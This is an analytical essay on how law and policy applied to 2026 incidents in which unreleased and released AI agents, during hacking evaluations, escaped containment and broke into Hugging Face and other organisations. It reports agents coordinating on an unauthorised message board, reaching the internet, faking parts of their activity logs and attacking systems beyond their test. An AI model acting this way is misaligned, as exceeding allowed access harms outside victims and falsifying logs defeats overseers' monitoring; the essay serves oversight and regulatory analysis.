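Voluntary terms can also become requirements. Ropes & Gray observes that once most of an industry follows a voluntary framework, others tend to treat it as the standard of care, and companies that stay out may face pressure to join. Safety frameworks also began as voluntary, and California made them compulsory after several developers had already adopted them.

A company can use the same flexibility to promise less. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged since 2023 to pause developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. This was the best-known promise of its kind, and it affected internal use because it covered training as well as release. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.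 The policy now relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic's staff began using the early Mythos Preview on the day of the change, so the old pledge never applied to that model's internal use.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the less careful companies would set the pace of development, and the world might be no safer. That is a serious argument, and the new risk reports gave outsiders such as METR something concrete to criticise. But a pledge to pause is most useful when competition is close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue without safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its pledge for those conditions, and nobody outside the company could enforce the original.

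California's law would not have prevented the change, because a developer may replace its framework with a weaker one if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

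## The 2026 incidents with unreleased models and which rules applied

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the hacking. OpenAI told the public a day after it realised its agents were responsible. California officials decided that state law had not required a report. Lawyers dispute the European Commission's view that the EU AI Act applied.

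### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public models have because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It also meant to keep the agents off the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and agents that got stuck began looking for answers outside the company.

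Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of the intrusion came from agents running Internal Model 1, which OpenAI (2026) described in a July update as a research prototype "never intended for public release". Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, copying some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, so the incident involved both a released model and an unreleased one.

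During training, an agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, security staff opened an incident. OpenAI says the people leading that response did not know about the agents' message board or its importance. They repaired the service and the tests resumed, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

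Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agent was responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the agent was its own. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July had started an investigation that led to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

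OpenAI's handling of the early signs is disputed, though these dates are not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, agreed not to assess its safeguards, its security failures or its response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says their study covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says it covered 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew then.

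The table shows whether the breach triggered each rule and how certain the answer is.

| Rule | Trigger | Did the breach trigger it? | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | No, according to the state | Disputed on the text |
| New York and Illinois laws | The same definition | No, because neither law's reporting duty was in force | Established |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident with a model that the Act covers | Yes, according to a Commission official | Disputed; no court has ruled |
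| US export controls | An export, or the release of controlled technology to a foreign national | Apparently not | Inference from OpenAI's account |
| Executive order of June 2026 | A planned release to trusted partners | Not for Internal Model 1 | Inference from the order's terms |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorisation | Probably not | Inference; depends on what staff knew |

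### California's definition of an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three require actual harm. These are death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The limit was deliberate. Amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Hugging Face had to repair its systems and lost some private data, but nobody was hurt.

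The fourth kind of incident involves a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, were unsure whether the agents had been deceptive. They thought the agents might simply have tried everything available, and nobody had yet reported whether the agents hid what they were doing. METR's August report found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to establish, since logs are one of the main ways a developer monitors its agents.

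The evaluation clause excludes only a test designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking on set tasks, and OpenAI did not expect an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading, that the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion, fits the wording better.

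The last part, increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet, and a reasonable official could decide it either way. Arnold and Llerena think the breach fell far short of the mass injuries or huge damage that SB 53 means by catastrophe. But the clause concerns what an incident demonstrates, not how much harm it caused. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed". SB 53 lists a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and that is roughly what happened here on a smaller scale.

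Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its finding about the logs 16 days later, and the office has not changed its position since. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

A report would have added little to the first account OpenAI published, in a blog post on 21 July. Reports are due within 15 days of discovery, so if discovery means 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August, two weeks after the post. The reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use, and it exempts these reports from public records requests. The post gave more information than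 the section requires, though OpenAI may have felt it had little choice once Hugging Face had announced the attack.

The date of discovery could be disputed in another case. A research team saw some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who ran the July response did not understand it. A company whose teams don't share what they see could miss a reporting deadline, such as New York's 72-hour limit, without anyone deciding to stay silent.

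Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition is circular. A company often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an incident demonstrates a higher risk, until someone investigates, and a report is meant to start that investigation. They would require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or exposes a failure of safety or security. OES is right that this would produce many more reports. Arnold and Llerena also suggest a short notice followed by a fuller account, which would limit the extra work.

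### Whether an evaluation counts as internal use

Internal deployment usually means using a model for real work. OpenAI got only a score from ExploitGym, so by that definition the agents were being tested. Arnold and Llerena still say OpenAI deployed the models, because they were more capable and less restricted than anything the public could use, and because they harmed an outsider.

Kwon and Casper's criteria for separating experiments from real use give mixed results for this test. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and its agents reached sensitive systems when they gained control of an internal research cluster. But the company used the results only to judge what the models could do. By the measures that matter most for danger, the test was riskier than much ordinary office use.

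Whether an incident is labelled a test matters most in Europe, because the AI Act excludes testing. Lawyers cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) say that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during a test, but says that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gives Hugging Face as an example.

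That policy is sensible, but the Act's text gives it little support. The exclusion for testing ends when a company supplies a model or starts using it, and an escape is neither of those. The Act does not exclude tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an accident. Recital 97, the strongest basis for covering in-house models, helps only if OpenAI had built Internal Model 1 into a working system for its own use in the Union, and OpenAI describes the model only as a research model.

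The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had put that model on the European market by 11 July, its duties to reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents already applied. Running a copy with weaker safeguards would not obviously suspend those duties. OpenAI could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol played a minor part, so the Commission's argument might cover the copied test data but not the main intrusion.

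The Act's scope is a bigger problem than whether the companies notified the Commission. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, a company has five days to report a serious security breach. Counted from 20 July, OpenAI's deadline was 25 July. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes Commission officials as saying that both companies told them about their incidents before the public knew. OpenAI therefore probably met the deadline, if that message counted as a report. How much more the Commission can demand is still in dispute.

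### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, and that the tests dated back to April.

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* explains that mistakes in setting up the tests had left Anthropic's models connected to the live internet. The same thing happened to Meta, but the cause at OpenAI was different.

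This difference makes Anthropic's breaches harder to bring under SB 53. The fourth kind of incident requires a model to deceive its developer to get around a control, and a model that never met a working control had nothing to get around. The more basic the developer's mistake, the less likely it is to have to report the result, which is a strange outcome for a safety law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta triggered SB 53.

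The Commission official's criterion, whether a model left its test environment, is also hard to apply to Anthropic's case because these tests had no effective boundary. A better criterion would be whether the model acted on systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. That would cover both companies' cases, regardless of how well either had built its test.

### The Medicare portal and a German website

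In June, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not receive a report until September. By comparison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of connecting its agents to the attack.

The AI laws would not have shortened the wait. Opening files injures nobody, so the incident falls outside the first three categories in SB 53. The fourth would again require deception and an increased catastrophic risk. Even on the Commission official's broad reading, the EU Act requires an effect on the European market.

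Even if an incident was reportable, the Australian government might not have been told about it. SB 53 requires developers to report to California, which may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not mention foreign governments or require the developer to tell the victim. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share the information it receives with non-EU countries, but only under a confidentiality agreement.

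Data-breach laws do not fill this gap well either. They generally require the organisation that holds the data to notify people, but an agency cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The developer may be the only one with a record of what its agent did.

A delay this long can happen because a company discovers an incident late, or because it discovers it early and waits to report it. Reporting deadlines limit only the wait, because they run from discovery. To discover incidents sooner, a developer has to check after each test what its agents did, and none of the three state laws specifically requires that.

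Mission Local also mentions that Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and the public learned of it from reporters in September. Because the website was German, the Commission would find it easier to show an effect in the Union than in the incident involving Hugging Face, an American company. The objection about testing would still apply if the agents were being trained or evaluated at the time.

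### Export law, the June order and computer crime

Export controls govern who receives a controlled item. OpenAI's account describes agents entering other companies' systems, not sending copies of its models abroad, so the breach was apparently not an export.

The Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic's Mythos 5 restricted only which nationalities could use the model. While the order was in force, an American employee would not have needed a licence to run a badly configured test.

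The voluntary review under the executive order of 2 June applies only when a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners. OpenAI planned no such release for Internal Model 1, so the review did not apply to it. The government had worked with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6, so it had helped to check the model with the smaller role in the breach. The White House Accord, whose signatories promise to stop their models from entering other systems in unintended ways, came ten weeks after the breach, too late to apply to it.

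Ordinary criminal law covers hacking, whatever tool the hacker uses. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. When KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, about a foreign state doing the same thing on purpose, he called it a likely violation of the Act.

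In the real case, the obstacle to prosecution is proving intent. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, so they would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but that is not evidence of what any employee wanted. The case for intent would be stronger if staff had restarted the tests in July expecting the agents to attack outsiders, but OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not understand what they were dealing with.

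A civil claim for negligence is easier to argue than a criminal charge. A victim would generally have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and the signs that staff saw in late May would be important evidence.

### Official inquiries up to December 2026

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. SB 53 also lets him sue a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, without proving that the hack was a critical safety incident. That could be the more useful route, since OpenAI promises in its framework to apply safeguards during development of its most dangerous models. But OpenAI would have a good defence if Internal Model 1 had not reached the level at which the framework requires those safeguards.

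At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the breach. It would at least have required yearly outside audits, although these could easily have missed events between May and July.

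Members of Congress have demanded important records from OpenAI, with little success so far, according to Mission Local. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats will take control of the committees that can compel a company to hand over documents. They won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

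In its inquiry into leading AI companies, the Federal Trade Commission can examine whether they misdescribed their safeguards to customers. It is less clear whether the agency could punish a company for saying nothing about an incident. Australia has held a hearing, but a hearing has limited force against a developer whose staff and records are in California.

The European Commission has asked the most detailed questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had written to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act. The Commission says its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI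 and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about effects in the EU suggests that officials are collecting evidence for their disputed reading of the Act.

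Several advocacy groups and members of the European Parliament want the Commission to follow up with its full powers, which include evaluating models, imposing fines and removing models from the market. Removal would have no effect on Internal Model 1, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it by 28 July. An evaluation would require OpenAI to reactivate the model, and a fine would probably lead to a court case over whether the Act covered the model.
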